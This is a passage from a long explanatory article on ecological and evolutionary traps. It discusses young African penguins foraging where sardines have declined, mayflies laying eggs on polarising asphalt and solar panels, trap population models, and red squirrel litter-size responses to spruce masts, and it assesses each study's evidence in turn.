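Fishing and environmental change then removed the fish and left the plankton. In Namibia, overfishing caused the sardine population to collapse, and jellyfish and low-energy fish called gobies replaced them. Off South Africa, heavy local fishing had already reduced the number of adult sardines in the 1950s. In the mid-1990s and 2000s, changes in temperature and salinity, together with fishing, shifted the spawning sardines and anchovies eastward. According to the University of Exeter, most boats kept fishing west of Cape Agulhas, Africa's southern tip, because of how the industry had developed. They therefore took a large share of the sardines left there.

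Ecologists have relied on much the same cue as the penguins. They often use satellite measurements of phytoplankton to predict where marine predators will feed, although the predators eat animals several steps further up the food chain. In *Spatial match-mismatch in the Benguela upwelling zone*, Grémillet, Lewis and colleagues (2008) checked how well phytoplankton, zooplankton, fish and two top predators overlapped in the Benguela: Cape gannets, which are fish-eating seabirds, and human fishing fleets. They concluded that satellite maps of phytoplankton are a limited guide to how top predators forage.

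### Following 54 young penguins

Between 2011 and 2013, Sherley and colleagues fitted satellite transmitters to 54 juveniles from eight colonies, which held about 87% of the world's African penguins. They tracked the birds for about 3,000 days in total, or eight weeks each on average. The juveniles travelled west or north to three main feeding areas: off Swakopmund in Namibia, off South Africa's west coast north of St Helena Bay, and around Cape Agulhas.

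To test whether currents had carried the penguins there, the researchers compared each bird's movements during its first five days at sea with those of the surface water. The birds were clearly not just drifting, because their directions were not correlated with the currents' and they swam at about 57 centimetres a second, while the currents moved at about 15.

To find out what the penguins were looking for, the researchers compared each foraging location with five random ones. The penguins preferred surface temperatures of about 14.5 to 17.5°C and chlorophyll levels of about 11 milligrams per cubic metre. They avoided a less productive area off Lüderitz in Namibia and the warmer water further east.

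At first this preference served the South African birds well. From May to July, they fed where surveys had found many young anchovies, which swim slowly and suit inexperienced hunters. As winter went on, the young fish moved south to spawn around Cape Agulhas, but the penguins did not follow. Many went north to waters where adult sardines used to gather in spring. In the past they would have arrived just as they became skilled enough to catch adult fish. Now the November surveys found no adult sardines or anchovies in the birds' late-winter and spring foraging areas more often than expected by chance. Only the penguins from the Eastern Cape, one of the three breeding regions, fed where adult fish were plentiful.

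### How much of the decline the trap explains

Sherley and colleagues then modelled the number of breeding pairs in the Western Cape, the region around Cape Town, from 2004 to 2015, both with the trap and with juveniles avoiding it. They set juvenile survival with the trap at 0.19, the average observed after 2001, when the spawning fish had shifted east. They set survival without the trap at 0.50, the average from before 2001. They also modelled the Eastern Cape for comparison.

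| Population in the model | Juvenile survival | Adult survival | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Cape with the trap | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Western Cape without the trap | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Eastern Cape | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The growth factor is the number of pairs in one year divided by the number the year before. A difference of 0.05 compounds over 11 years. The model gave 2,531 pairs in 2015 with the trap and 5,026 without it.

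But the population shrinks even without the trap, by 16% a year instead of 21%, so the trap explains about a quarter of the yearly loss. Working backwards from the growth factors gives a starting population in the model of roughly 34,000 pairs in 2004, which would have fallen by about 85% without the trap and 93% with it.

Adult deaths explain more of the decline. Without the trap, juveniles in the Western Cape survive about as well as those in the Eastern Cape, but the growth factor is still only 0.84, compared with 0.98 in the Eastern Cape. In the model, Western Cape pairs also raise more young, so lower adult survival accounts for the whole gap.

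Even the trap's share of the decline is uncertain. The 95% credible intervals for the two Western Cape growth factors overlap (0.75–0.84 and 0.79–0.88). The two juvenile survival figures also come from different periods, not from birds that fed in different waters, so if anything else killed more juveniles after 2001, the model includes those deaths in the trap's effect.

### Preference is clearer than fitness

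Of the three criteria for a trap, preference has the best support here, because Sherley and colleagues followed the choices of individual birds.

Exclusion by adults is unlikely to fully explain where juvenile penguins forage. Adults exclude juveniles from their foraging groups, which might force the young birds into poor waters. But juveniles from the Eastern Cape reached waters rich in fish, and the other juveniles consistently chose a particular temperature and chlorophyll level.

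The evidence on fitness is less direct. Eight weeks of tracking cannot show which birds survived their first year, and Sherley and colleagues did not compare survival between tracked birds that fed in different areas. They inferred the harm from the lack of fish and from earlier work linking scarce sardines to low penguin survival at Robben and Dassen islands, near Cape Town. For Namibia, they had no fish surveys to match with the tracks and relied on the known collapse of the sardines. The inference is reasonable, since a young penguin is unlikely to thrive where there is little to eat, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

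### Why adults are not caught

After breeding, adults head for better feeding grounds on the central and eastern Agulhas Bank, the continental shelf south of Africa. They may have learned where to go, since long-lived marine animals can take years to find reliable feeding areas. If so, many young penguins die before they learn. Alternatively, the adults may be the birds that happened to search elsewhere when they were young and so survived. Tracking the same individuals from their first trip into adulthood would help to separate these explanations. *Exploration during early life*, a study that tracked juvenile king penguins alongside non-breeding adults, concluded that both innate and learned processes could guide their movements.

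Adults avoided the trap but still faced the food shortage. *High adult mortality of African Penguins Spheniscus demersus in South Africa* (Crawford, Sherley and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about 62,000 breeding birds from Dassen and Robben islands, about 95% of those that had bred there in 2004, died for lack of food between 2004 and 2011. Sardines had fallen below a quarter of their maximum recorded abundance, and in 2006 the fishery took 80% of those west of Cape Agulhas.

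Many of the adults probably died because of the annual moult. Penguins replace all their feathers at once and must stay ashore without food for about 21 days, so they starve if they cannot fatten up beforehand or recover quickly afterwards. These deaths alone do not show that the adults were in a trap, because they may have had nowhere better to go. But some adults moulted at a colony further southeast, where there may have been more food, so returning to the usual colony may have been the worse choice for the others.

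### Fishing closures and the penguins' status in 2026

Closing the waters around colonies to fishing mainly helps adults, which feed nearby while they raise chicks, and does little for juveniles hundreds of kilometres away. Sherley and colleagues therefore recommended suspending fishing whenever fish stocks fall below a critical level, but South Africa's best-known measures have focused on the colonies.

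In 2008 South Africa began a long experiment in closing the waters around some colonies to purse-seine boats, which surround shoals with a large net. *Correction to 'Bayesian inference reveals positive but subtle effects'* reanalyses the results for chick condition, chick survival and population growth, and the effects were, as the original title says, positive but subtle. *Commercial fishery no-take zones for African penguins minimize fisheries losses* later concluded that the existing no-take zones did little for penguins at five of the six largest colonies. In March 2025, the Pretoria High Court ordered new zones around six colonies, under a settlement between conservation groups and the fishing industry. BirdLife South Africa (2025), one of those groups, expects them to protect meaningful foraging areas for the next decade.

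The closures probably matter most when fish are scarce. Penguin researchers writing for allAfrica reported that about 20% of penguins from Robben and Dassen islands foraged in the same areas as fishing boats in 2016, a poor year for fish, compared with 4% in better years. The new zone around Robben Island extends 20 kilometres and covers an area where this overlap had been among the highest.

The International Union for Conservation of Nature listed the species as critically endangered in 2024. Mongabay's *Population crash means African penguins are now critically endangered* (2024) puts the population at about 141,000 pairs in the mid-1950s and 9,900 in 2023.

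The regional pattern has reversed since the tracking study. Sherley, Makhado and colleagues (2024), in *The African Penguin Spheniscus demersus should be considered Critically Endangered*, reported that the Eastern Cape population, whose juveniles had found plenty of fish, had declined by 13% a year over the previous decade, while the Western Cape population was falling by less than 1.5% a year. The Western Cape decline is far slower than the 21% in the model, so survival there must have improved. Counts of pairs cannot show whether juveniles now feed elsewhere, whether they find more fish in the same places, or whether more adults are surviving.

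The eastern decline probably had other causes. allAfrica's *Numbers of breeding pairs in Algoa Bay have bounced back* reports a recovery at Eastern Cape colonies after ships stopped refuelling in the bay. Xinhua's *Critically endangered African penguin numbers rise at South African breeding colony* (2026) reports 790 pairs at one western colony, Boulders Beach in Cape Town, up from 698 the year before.

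A month later, sardines began dying along the South African coast. Tests detected pilchard herpesvirus, which scientists had never reported in the country. According to GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026), Australia lost close to 70% of its adult sardines by weight in an outbreak in the 1990s. In September, BirdLife South Africa told GroundUp that penguins were losing weight at two colonies on the south coast but not on the west coast, and that it was too early for firm conclusions. Coetzee, who works for the department that regulates the fishery, argued in *Response to sardine mortality must be grounded in science and evidence* (2026) that the evidence did not establish widespread starvation.

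On 12 November, the South African government said it had received no reports of further sardine deaths since 23 October, and none of any impact on predators. This is hard to reconcile with the weight loss that BirdLife had publicly described, unless the government considered the cause of that loss unproven. The government extended interim catch limits while it prepared a survey of the remaining fish.

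The virus could make the trap worse, because it kills sardines without changing the water temperature or the amount of plankton. If it has killed them along the whole coast, though, penguins face a general shortage and have few better places to go. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), an opinion article, points out that closing an area to fishing helps penguins only if enough fish remain.

### Reef fish and sturgeon

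Two recent studies describe other animals whose cues may have stopped predicting good conditions. In one, *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss*, the cue is the presence of adult fish. The researchers surveyed a small damselfish on 379 coral colonies in Papua New Guinea during an outbreak of coral-eating starfish. Where most of the coral was alive, adults almost never used dead colonies. Where more than three-quarters of the colonies were dead, the remaining live ones held over twice the usual density of fish, and some adults had settled on dead coral. Juveniles followed them, although live coral remained nearby.

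The adults were probably escaping from crowds, which may have been their best option. The juveniles are better candidates for a trap, because the presence of adults no longer indicated healthy coral. A choice experiment with 100 juveniles confirmed that they avoid severe crowding. The model predicted that most would leave a crowded colony above 317 fish per square metre if the alternative was a live colony with only two residents, and above 412 if the alternative was dead, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment did not offer a choice between a dead colony with adults and an empty live one, so the evidence that adults attract juveniles to dead coral comes from the survey. Adult numbers fell by 54% within a year, but the researchers did not measure fitness and say their results meet only some of the criteria for a trap.

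Lake sturgeon, large river-spawning fish of North America, use rising water temperature and the new moon as cues to spawn. In cold water, the larvae of early spawners take about 30 days to develop, so they drift downstream at night around the next new moon, when darkness hides them from predators. In warmer water, larvae develop faster and are smaller. In one comparison, larvae at 18.3°C were ready to drift 13.5 days earlier than larvae at 15.4°C, which is enough to move the drift from a new moon to a full one.

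In *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk*, Riedy, Wassink and colleagues (2026) tested the consequences in artificial streams. They reared eggs from eight families at 10°C or 18°C and released the larvae among predatory rock bass in 64 one-hour trials. They also varied the light and the number of other prey drifting with the larvae. According to their statistical model, 69% of the cold-reared larvae survived in darkness with plenty of other prey around. Under simulated moonlight, survival fell to 43% for cold-reared larvae and was 19% for warm-reared larvae. Scarcity of other prey had the largest effect of any single factor, reducing the survival of cold-reared larvae in darkness to 17%.

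Riedy and colleagues conclude that sturgeon are vulnerable to an evolutionary trap. The experiment shows that bad timing is dangerous for larvae, but late spawning was not clearly better in these trials. Late larvae are usually small and drift when there is little other prey, and the model estimates that 19% survive those conditions in darkness and 6% in moonlight. In the wild, late-spawning females have had higher reproductive success than early ones, but the number of mates also affects that success. To show that early spawners are trapped, researchers would need to compare how many offspring early and late spawners produce in warm years.

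## Mayflies that lay eggs on asphalt

When mayflies lay their eggs on a road, all the eggs die. The harm is therefore clearer than it was for the penguins, where researchers had good evidence of preference but had to infer much of the harm. Mayflies grow up in streams and lakes and live only briefly as winged adults. A female produces a packet of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, which she normally lays on water.

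Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, rejected two earlier explanations of this behaviour. Some entomologists had thought that swarming mayflies used roads as landmarks, but mayflies do not lay eggs on their landmarks. Others had thought that wet roads shone like water, but the mayflies that the team watched beside a mountain creek near Budapest also laid on completely dry asphalt.

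### How insects recognise water

The electric field of direct sunlight vibrates in every direction at right angles to the light's path. A flat water surface reflects horizontal vibrations more strongly than vertical ones, so the reflected light is partly horizontally polarised. According to Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues (2018), in *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa*, water has always been the main source of polarised light on land, which made this light a highly reliable cue. More than 300 species of aquatic insects are known to fly towards it when they search for water.

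If *H* is the intensity of the horizontally vibrating light and *V* that of the vertical, the degree of horizontal polarisation is

(*H* − *V*)/(*H* + *V*).

At the Brewster angle, about 53° from the vertical for water and 57.5° for asphalt, a smooth surface reflects no vertical vibrations. But some light enters the water, scatters off the bottom or floating particles, and comes back out with slightly more vertical vibration than horizontal. If the surface reflects 8 units of horizontal light, and the light from below adds 2 horizontal units and 3 vertical ones, the degree of polarisation is (10 − 3)/(10 + 3), or 54%. Dark asphalt absorbs whatever light enters it, so only the 8 horizontal units remain and the degree of polarisation is 100%.

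According to Robertson and colleagues, light reflected from natural waters is usually about 30% to 80% polarised, while light reflected from asphalt, glass buildings, cars and solar panels is 95% to 100% polarised. Ecologists call the light from these artificial surfaces polarised light pollution. In natural waters, stronger polarisation can indicate deeper or calmer water. Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026) therefore suggest in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* that a preference for the most strongly polarised light may once have been useful.

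### Black plastic, white plastic and foil

Kriska and colleagues laid one-by-two-metre sheets of different materials on the road on evenings when mayflies were swarming. They counted how many landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds. On one evening in May 1996, 14 such counts totalled 530 landings on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil. The table combines their counts for this species, *Rhithrogena semicolorata*, over three evenings. Not every sheet was out each evening, so the last column compares each material with the black plastic beside it.

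| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100) | Degree of polarisation | Landings per 100 on black plastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23 | 55% | 100 |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18 | 15% | 18 |
| Matt black cloth | 24 | 9% | 4 |
| Shiny white plastic | 98 | 8% | 2 |
| Matt white cloth | 100 | 3% | 1 |
| Aluminium foil | 100 | 3% | 1 |

Brightness cannot explain these choices. The mayflies ignored the brightest surfaces, but matt black cloth also attracted almost none, though it was about as dark as the black plastic. Heat cannot explain them either, because the sheets were all at the same temperature. The road was warmer than the creek, which kept the mayflies active about 15 minutes longer in the evening, but this would not make them prefer one sheet to another. Kriska and colleagues ruled out smell without testing it, reasoning that the black and white plastics should have smelled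 the same because both were polyethylene.

The direction of polarisation also mattered. When the researchers carried the black plastic slowly along, keeping it level, the swarm followed. When they held it upright, so that the light it reflected no longer vibrated horizontally, the mayflies ignored it. The researchers also netted mayflies from the plastic and released them elsewhere. Those released on the other materials left and returned to the plastic, while those released on a second black sheet immediately resumed mating and laying eggs.

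None of these tests offered the mayflies water, so Kriska and colleagues inferred from measurements of the road and the creek that asphalt could be more attractive. Ripples and light from the creek bed made the creek's polarisation weak and patchy, while the road's was more uniform. Trees also shaded much of the creek, and mayflies mate only under open sky. The study still met Robertson and Hutto's criteria for a trap, because mayflies need only find the road as attractive as the water.

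Other insects make the same mistake. *Polarized vision in the eyes of the most effective predators*, a review of dragonfly vision, describes dragonflies trying to lay eggs on black plastic in Swiss strawberry fields and laying them on the bonnet of a parked car. Natural surfaces can also cause the mistake. Tar pits trapped water insects in the Pleistocene, probably because the tar also reflected strongly polarised light.

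### Supernormal stimuli

Kriska and colleagues called the light from asphalt a supernormal stimulus because they thought it attracted mayflies more strongly than the light from water. Niko Tinbergen described a classic example in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). When he offered oystercatchers, a kind of shorebird, a choice between a normal egg and an enormous artificial one, they usually chose the enormous one. Real eggs never reach that size, so natural selection had not set an upper limit on the preference. Similarly, a rule such as "choose the most strongly polarised surface" works well as long as every such surface is water.

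The original measurements only partly support calling asphalt a supernormal stimulus. In the comparison with the test sheets, the degree of polarisation was 31% for dry asphalt and 51% for wet asphalt, both within the range of natural waters. The values would have been higher if the camera had been at the Brewster angle. Whether a road is a stronger cue than water therefore depends on how dark and smooth the road is, where the insect is flying, and which water it could have chosen instead.

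Robertson and colleagues tested the response more directly on flies with aquatic young. They set out oil-filled trays in five shades beside five tributaries of the Hudson River. The degree of polarisation was below that of natural water in one shade (16%), within its range in two (28% and 51%), and above it in two (87% and about 99%). They caught 6,720 flies. In all seven families common enough to analyse, catches generally kept rising with polarisation beyond the range of natural water, though two families were less numerous in the blackest trays than in the next darkest.

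Distance from the river also mattered, but its effect varied by family. Black flies responded more steeply to polarisation the closer the trays were to the water, while biting midges and long-legged flies responded more steeply at 50 metres than at 5. Moving a dark surface away from a river may therefore help some insects and not others.

Strong lures can also be useful to people, who set lures on purpose in many cases. For example, Kriska and colleagues suggested that researchers could use a few square metres of black plastic to bring a whole mayfly swarm within reach.

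### White lines on solar panels

Solar panels must be dark and smooth to absorb light, so they can't be made pale. In 2010, Horváth and colleagues tried adding white borders and grids. White paint scatters light and hardly polarises it, so the lines break up the polarised area. *Make Sure Your Solar Isn't An Insect Magnet*, an article on the Australian solar-energy website SolarQuotes, says the white lines made panels up to 26 times less attractive to insects, which is the largest reduction rather than the average. Enviweb, a Czech environmental news site, reports that the grid reduced the panel's performance by an estimated 1.8%, and that the experiment measured attraction but not reproduction.

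Forgan and colleagues tested two explanations for why the lines work. Insects might judge a surface by the share of it that polarises light, or they might avoid one divided into small pieces. In 2023 the researchers set seven oil-filled black trays beside the Shenandoah River in Virginia on six evenings. White lines covered 0%, 2.2%, 6.5% or 11% of each tray. In some trays the lines crossed and cut the black area into pieces, and in others they covered the same area without dividing it.

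For long-legged flies, which made up about two-thirds of the catch, covering 2.2% of the tray with white reduced captures by 57.6%. Dividing the black area made no difference. Forgan and colleagues interpret this as support for the first explanation, but a simple average would have changed very little when 97.8% of the tray was still black. Either the flies respond very strongly to small differences, or something else about the lines deters them. Adding white beyond 2.2% had a much smaller effect. For the other aquatic flies combined, dividing the surface lowered catches at 2.2% white but raised them at 6.5%, which may reflect different responses among the pooled families. The trays caught too few mayflies to test.

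Another option is to change the panel's texture, but the results are mixed. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* describes covers moulded from rose petals. These covers were almost unattractive to horseflies and to one species of mayfly. But in *Polarized light pollution of matte solar panels*, Száz, Mihályi and colleagues (2016) found that a matt coating that made panels less attractive to horseflies could make them more attractive to mayflies under overcast skies. White lines seem safer where several kinds of insect are at risk.

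### Evidence from solar farms

Most of these experiments used test panels or trays. Forgan and colleagues wrote that nobody had studied how attractive solar panels are to aquatic insects in the landscapes where they are installed. They added that many panels already have pale lines between their cells for engineering reasons, so the industry may have partly solved the problem by accident.

*Here comes the sun* (2021), a student project, offers a little evidence for this. The student watched dragonflies and damselflies at a solar array planted with prairie and saw none laying eggs on the panels, which had white grids. The grids may be the reason, but the insects also mostly stayed outside the array.

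*The impacts of photovoltaic installations on biodiversity* (Soubelet, Goffaux and Salomon, 2026) reviews recent work on solar farms and wildlife. It still relies on the 2010 experiment for insects laying eggs on panels. It reports that solar farms can benefit some other animals, especially on previously degraded or intensively farmed land. It also discusses whether water birds mistake solar farms for lakes. Many studies found no strong evidence of this, though a recent one found less bird diversity beside panels than at nearby natural wetlands.

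The newest field test of polarised surfaces, *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* (Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026), found less attraction than the researchers had expected. They worked at four sites in western Mexico, ranging from a nature reserve with no cars to a town where satellite images showed 257. Beside the natural water at each site, they put two strongly polarising trays and two weakly polarising ones, with one of each pair holding water and the other dry. Some species preferred the strongly polarising trays, but most of the species present did not come to them. The researchers had also predicted that insects in the town would have evolved to be less attracted to such surfaces, but found few significant differences between the sites.

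These results are encouraging for dragonflies but do not show that solar farms are harmless to them. The tests used trays rather than solar panels, and 130 of the 136 insects recorded were males, although females choose where to lay eggs. There was also only one site at each level of pollution, so any effect of the cars would be hard to separate from other differences between the sites.

### What a trap does to a population

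*How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson 2012) used a model to compare two ways in which a trap can form. In the simulated landscape, a population could grow by 7% a year in the better of two habitats and by 2% in the other, and the animals could not live on the surrounding land. In one scenario, the better habitat deteriorated until animals there no longer replaced themselves, but they still preferred it. In the other, both habitats stayed as they were, and some of the surrounding land became attractive without becoming good enough to sustain a population. The amount and quality of trap habitat were the same in both scenarios.

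Both kinds of trap reduced the population, but over the next 100 years populations were more likely to die out when good habitat had deteriorated than when the trap was new habitat. When the trap was new habitat, some animals still bred in the good habitat and made up for part of the losses. Deterioration also left a poorer landscape overall, but a smaller difference in extinction risk remained after Fletcher and colleagues corrected for this.

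Fletcher and colleagues put roads, buildings and solar farms in the second, less dangerous group because these add a trap without changing the stream. But their model is based on migratory birds that defend territories. Each territory in the trap holds only one occupant, so later arrivals can't settle there once the trap is full. A road never fills up this way, and eggs laid on it have no chance of surviving. The model may therefore understate the danger to mayflies.

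The same difference matters for the argument in *Ecological traps in changing environments* (Kokko and Sutherland, 2001) that traps do most harm to small populations. In one of the paper's examples, a landscape has 1,000 breeding sites, and the animals prefer 140 of them. Suppose the preferred sites deteriorate until a pair there raises 0.2 young a year, while a pair elsewhere still raises 1. If there are only 140 pairs, they all get preferred sites and average 0.2 young. If there are 700 pairs, competition forces 560 of them into the better sites, and the average rises to 0.84.

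An Allee effect occurs when a population grows more slowly, or shrinks, because it is small. Here, competition protects the population by keeping most animals out of the trap. A run of bad years can remove that protection, after which the population may settle at a much lower size or die out. Kokko and Sutherland found that severe enough deterioration made extinction certain, even though the less preferred habitat alone could have supported more than half the original population.

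Kokko and Sutherland mention mayflies as an example of animals misjudging habitat, but the mechanism they describe does not clearly apply to mayflies. Because a road does not fill up, a large swarm may lose the same share of its females as a small one. If a share *q* of females lay on roads and each of the others leaves *R* daughters that survive to breed, the population shrinks when *R*(1 − *q*) is less than 1. If *R* is 3 when larvae are scarce and have plenty of food, the population could lose up to two-thirds of its females in every generation without dying out. Each female lays thousands of eggs, and most young die before breeding even in a healthy stream, so a road covered in eggs is not in itself evidence of a decline.

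No one has reported the measurements needed to settle the question. The penguin projection used survival rates from before and after the fish moved, but neither *q* nor *R* is known for mayflies. Forgan and colleagues describe the effect of solar panels on insect populations as unclear. Many mayfly species have declined severely, but Kriska and colleagues attribute this to farming, urban development and drainage, which often come with new roads. To separate the causes, researchers could count the adults emerging from similar streams for several years, then cover or roughen the asphalt beside some of the streams and see whether numbers there recover.

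## Red squirrels: false cues and errors that pay

A mayfly that lays her eggs on a road loses them all, so her mistake is clear within an evening. Most animals make the same kind of decision several times in their lives, and a response that does badly one year may do well in another. Researchers can judge such a response only by following individuals for years and counting their surviving young. Biologists have done this since 1987 with North American red squirrels in the spruce forests of Canada's Yukon.

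Two studies of this population are directly relevant to evolutionary traps. In 2013, researchers faked a cue and recorded how mothers responded, but did not report whether the response harmed them. Ten years later, members of the same team calculated how right and wrong responses affect a mother's lifetime success, without measuring the cue.

### Spruce cones and squirrel numbers

The squirrels live mainly on white spruce seeds. Every four to seven years the trees produce an enormous crop of cones, called a mast, and in the years between they produce few or none. Each squirrel defends a territory around its midden, an underground store of cones. A young squirrel that has no territory by its first winter dies.

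The cones of a mast ripen in autumn, months after mothers give birth, and allow many more of that year's young to survive the winter. By the next spring the forest is crowded, and the young born then have to compete for territories. Over three decades, density on the study areas ranged from 0.53 to 4.28 squirrels per hectare. A mother would therefore do best to have a large litter before a mast and fast-growing pups when the forest is crowded.

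### Calls from neighbours that were not there

Red squirrels defend their territories with a call named a rattle. The more rattles a squirrel hears, the more neighbours it usually has. In *Density Triggers Maternal Hormones That Increase Adaptive Offspring Growth*, Dantzer, Newman and colleagues (2013) faked this cue by playing recorded rattles to 19 females, which made the forest sound as if it held 4.92 squirrels per hectare, close to the highest density on record. Another 19 females heard bird calls instead and had a perceived density of 0.81 squirrels per hectare.

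The 67 pups whose mothers heard rattles grew significantly faster than the 65 control pups, although their mothers had no extra food. They grew about as fast as 55 pups from an area where the researchers provided food and the squirrels really were more numerous. In the control group, pups from larger litters grew more slowly, as one would expect if siblings share a fixed supply of milk. The recordings weakened this effect by about two-thirds. Mothers were evidently already able to raise faster-growing pups, and did so when they heard what sounded like many neighbors.

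Stress hormones appear to link the rattles a female hears to her pups' growth. In 49 samples of droppings, breakdown products of cortisol were 30% more concentrated in females that heard rattles than in controls. When the researchers then fed cortisol to pregnant females, the pups grew 41% faster than those of control mothers, though this comparison included only 27 pups.

The p-values in the paper match one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the rise in hormones would still be significant (*p* about 0.03), but the association between mothers' natural hormone levels and pup growth over six years would fall just short (*p* about 0.055). The feeding experiment is therefore the better evidence that cortisol affects growth.

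*Decoupling the effects of food and density on life‐history plasticity*, a review of the squirrel project's field experiments, still concludes that the sound of a crowd can change how squirrels breed in much the same way as extra food does. *Forecasting the future*, a similar experiment on blue tits, had a different outcome. Females that heard recordings of other blue tits laid eggs with less testosterone than females that heard chaffinches, but the number of eggs did not differ. A false impression of crowding can thus also alter what mother birds pass on to their young, though not necessarily in a way that speeds up growth.

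### Does fast growth pay only in a crowd?

Whether the recordings misled the mothers into a worse outcome depends on the benefit of fast growth at low density. In 23 years of records on 463 females, Dantzer and colleagues found that mothers with faster-growing pups had more pups survive the winter if spring density was high. At low density, faster growth brought no benefit, and in some years it was a disadvantage. This makes sense if heavier young squirrels win more contests for territories, because these contests matter little when many territories are vacant. Squirrels born in crowded years also have shorter adult lives, which may be a delayed harm from growing fast.

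On this account, a mother that hears neighbours who do not exist speeds up her pups' growth without benefit. But later studies have not supported the idea that fast growth helps pups more in a crowd. Petrullo, Delaney and colleagues (2022), in *The glucocorticoid response to environmental change*, analysed 1,104 litters over 32 years in the same population. Fast growth helped pups survive overall, but density made no significant difference to how much it helped (*p* = 0.52). Crowding instead favoured mothers that gave birth early. Petrullo, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *A future food boom rescues the negative effects of early-life adversity*, analysed the survival of 3,699 juveniles and also found no significant effect of density on the benefit of fast growth. The estimated benefit was slightly smaller at high density.

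The 2022 paper suggests that the benefit may be intermittent or depend on other conditions. That is plausible, since McAdam and Boutin, in *Variation in Viability Selection Among Cohorts of Juvenile Red Squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus)*, had already found that selection on growth varied across 13 annual cohorts of young. But if fast growth helps at any density, the mothers that heard the recordings may have benefited their pups. It would then be unclear why mothers do not always raise fast-growing pups, unless the drawback appears later in life.

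The hormone results have held up better. In 1,298 samples from 165 squirrels, Petrullo and colleagues (2022) confirmed that stress hormones rise with density. But the hormones also rose when lynx were common and after cold winters, although winter temperature had no detectable effect on which litters did best. So cortisol is not a specific signal of crowding. If it speeds up growth, a cold winter might too, regardless of density.

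Dantzer, van Kesteren and colleagues, in *Maternal glucocorticoids promote offspring growth without inducing oxidative stress or shortening telomeres*, fed cortisol to a larger number of mothers. Pups whose mothers received it late in pregnancy grew 17% faster than controls, less than half the effect in the first trial. They were also 8.3% lighter around birth, so some of this may have been catch-up growth. Pups whose mothers received it while nursing grew 35% more slowly, so a hormonal cue can have opposite effects a few weeks apart. None of these later studies repeated the playback, so the evidence for a response to the false calls still comes only from the original 38 females.

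### Four outcomes of betting on a mast

A mother has to set her litter size before the cones appear. In *Phenotype–environment mismatch errors enhance lifetime fitness in wild red squirrels*, Petrullo, Boutin and colleagues (2023) sorted 2,729 litters from 31 years by whether the litter was large or small and whether a mast followed. They measured a mother's success by her number of recruits, the pups that survived to join the breeding population.

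| Autumn after the birth | Litter | Outcome | Share of litters in such years | Pups recruited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mast | Large | True positive | 53.4% | 2.11 |
| Mast | Small | False negative | 23.1% | 1.07 |
| No mast | Large | False positive | 26.7% | About as many as from a small litter |
| No mast | Small | True negative | 73.3% (the remainder) | About as many as from a large litter |

The mast-year shares leave out mothers that had a small first litter and then a second litter the same year. The researchers counted these mothers separately. A second litter made up for only part of the loss.

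The paper mistakenly describes the difference between 2.11 and 1.07 pups as a 97% decrease. The difference of 1.04 pups is 97% of the lower figure, but a decrease should be calculated from the higher one, which gives 49%. A mother that misses a mast therefore loses about half of that year's recruits.

The paper's definition of a large litter as three pups or more is also hard to reconcile with the average litter of 3.0 pups in a non-mast year. If only 26.7% of litters had three or more pups, those litters would have to average at least 5.7 pups to produce that mean. A line at four pups would fit the figures better. The comparison between larger and smaller litters still stands, but the exact percentages may be unreliable.

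Each missed mast lowered the number of pups a female recruited over her lifetime by 30%, while each correct response raised it by 12.5%. Three correct responses would roughly cancel one miss, since 0.7 × 1.125³ is about 1. Few squirrels could manage this, because half of the females die by the age of three and a half, none in the study lived beyond eight, and 54% never saw a mast. Large litters in years without a mast had no detectable effect on a mother's lifetime total.

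### Why too many large litters can be the best policy

The threshold rule for cues shows roughly how lopsided these gains and losses are. Suppose a mast comes one year in five and a mother cannot tell which. A large litter gains her 1.04 recruits in the mast year, so she should have one every year as long as she loses fewer than 0.26 recruits by it in each of the other four. Petrullo and colleagues (2022) found that mothers recruited an average of 0.53 pups in non-mast years. A large litter would have to reduce that number by about half before a mother with no information did better with a smaller one, and the 2023 study found hardly any loss. Any cue that raises the chance of a mast above one in five favors a large litter even more.

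Petrullo and colleagues (2023) also found that each false positive (a large litter in a non-mast year) raised a female's chance of avoiding a false negative (missing a mast) by 67%. They interpret this as a bias towards the less harmful error, as in Nesse's smoke detector principle. A simpler explanation is that some females tend to have large litters in any year, whatever cues they receive, and this tendency might benefit them just as much.

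Litter sizes were not assigned experimentally, which also affects the estimated benefit of a larger litter. Mothers with large litters may have been healthier or had better territories, and might have recruited more pups anyway. If so, 1.04 pups overstates a mother's gain from having a larger litter before a mast. The extra food experiment does not remove this problem, because it manipulated the mothers' diet rather than their litter sizes.

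Mothers miss masts surprisingly often if false positives do them so little harm. *Seed masting causes fluctuations in optimum litter size* (McAdam, Boutin and colleagues, 2019) used records from 28 years, including five mast years, and found that litters were close to the best size in ordinary years but much too small in mast years. The best litter size is about 5.2 pups before a mast and 3.0 in other years, but the average litter rises only from 3.0 to 3.5. So although mothers sometimes enlarge their litters when no mast follows, they make less than a quarter of the ideal adjustment when one does.

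A weak response could still be the best one available if the cue predicts masts poorly. The cue's reliability is unknown because the researchers inferred the cue from the mast that followed. They suspect that hormone-like chemicals in the spruce trees affect the squirrels' physiology, but did not measure them. When they describe a mother as responding "in the absence of the cue", they mean only that she had a large litter and no mast came. She may have ignored her cues, or the trees may have given off a misleading one.

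Experience did not seem to help, as first-time mothers were about 1.5 times less likely to choose the wrong litter size than mothers that had bred before. The researchers point out that most females breed only once, so a first litter may be their only chance. Younger mothers may also be more sensitive to the chemicals.

### The pups bear the cost

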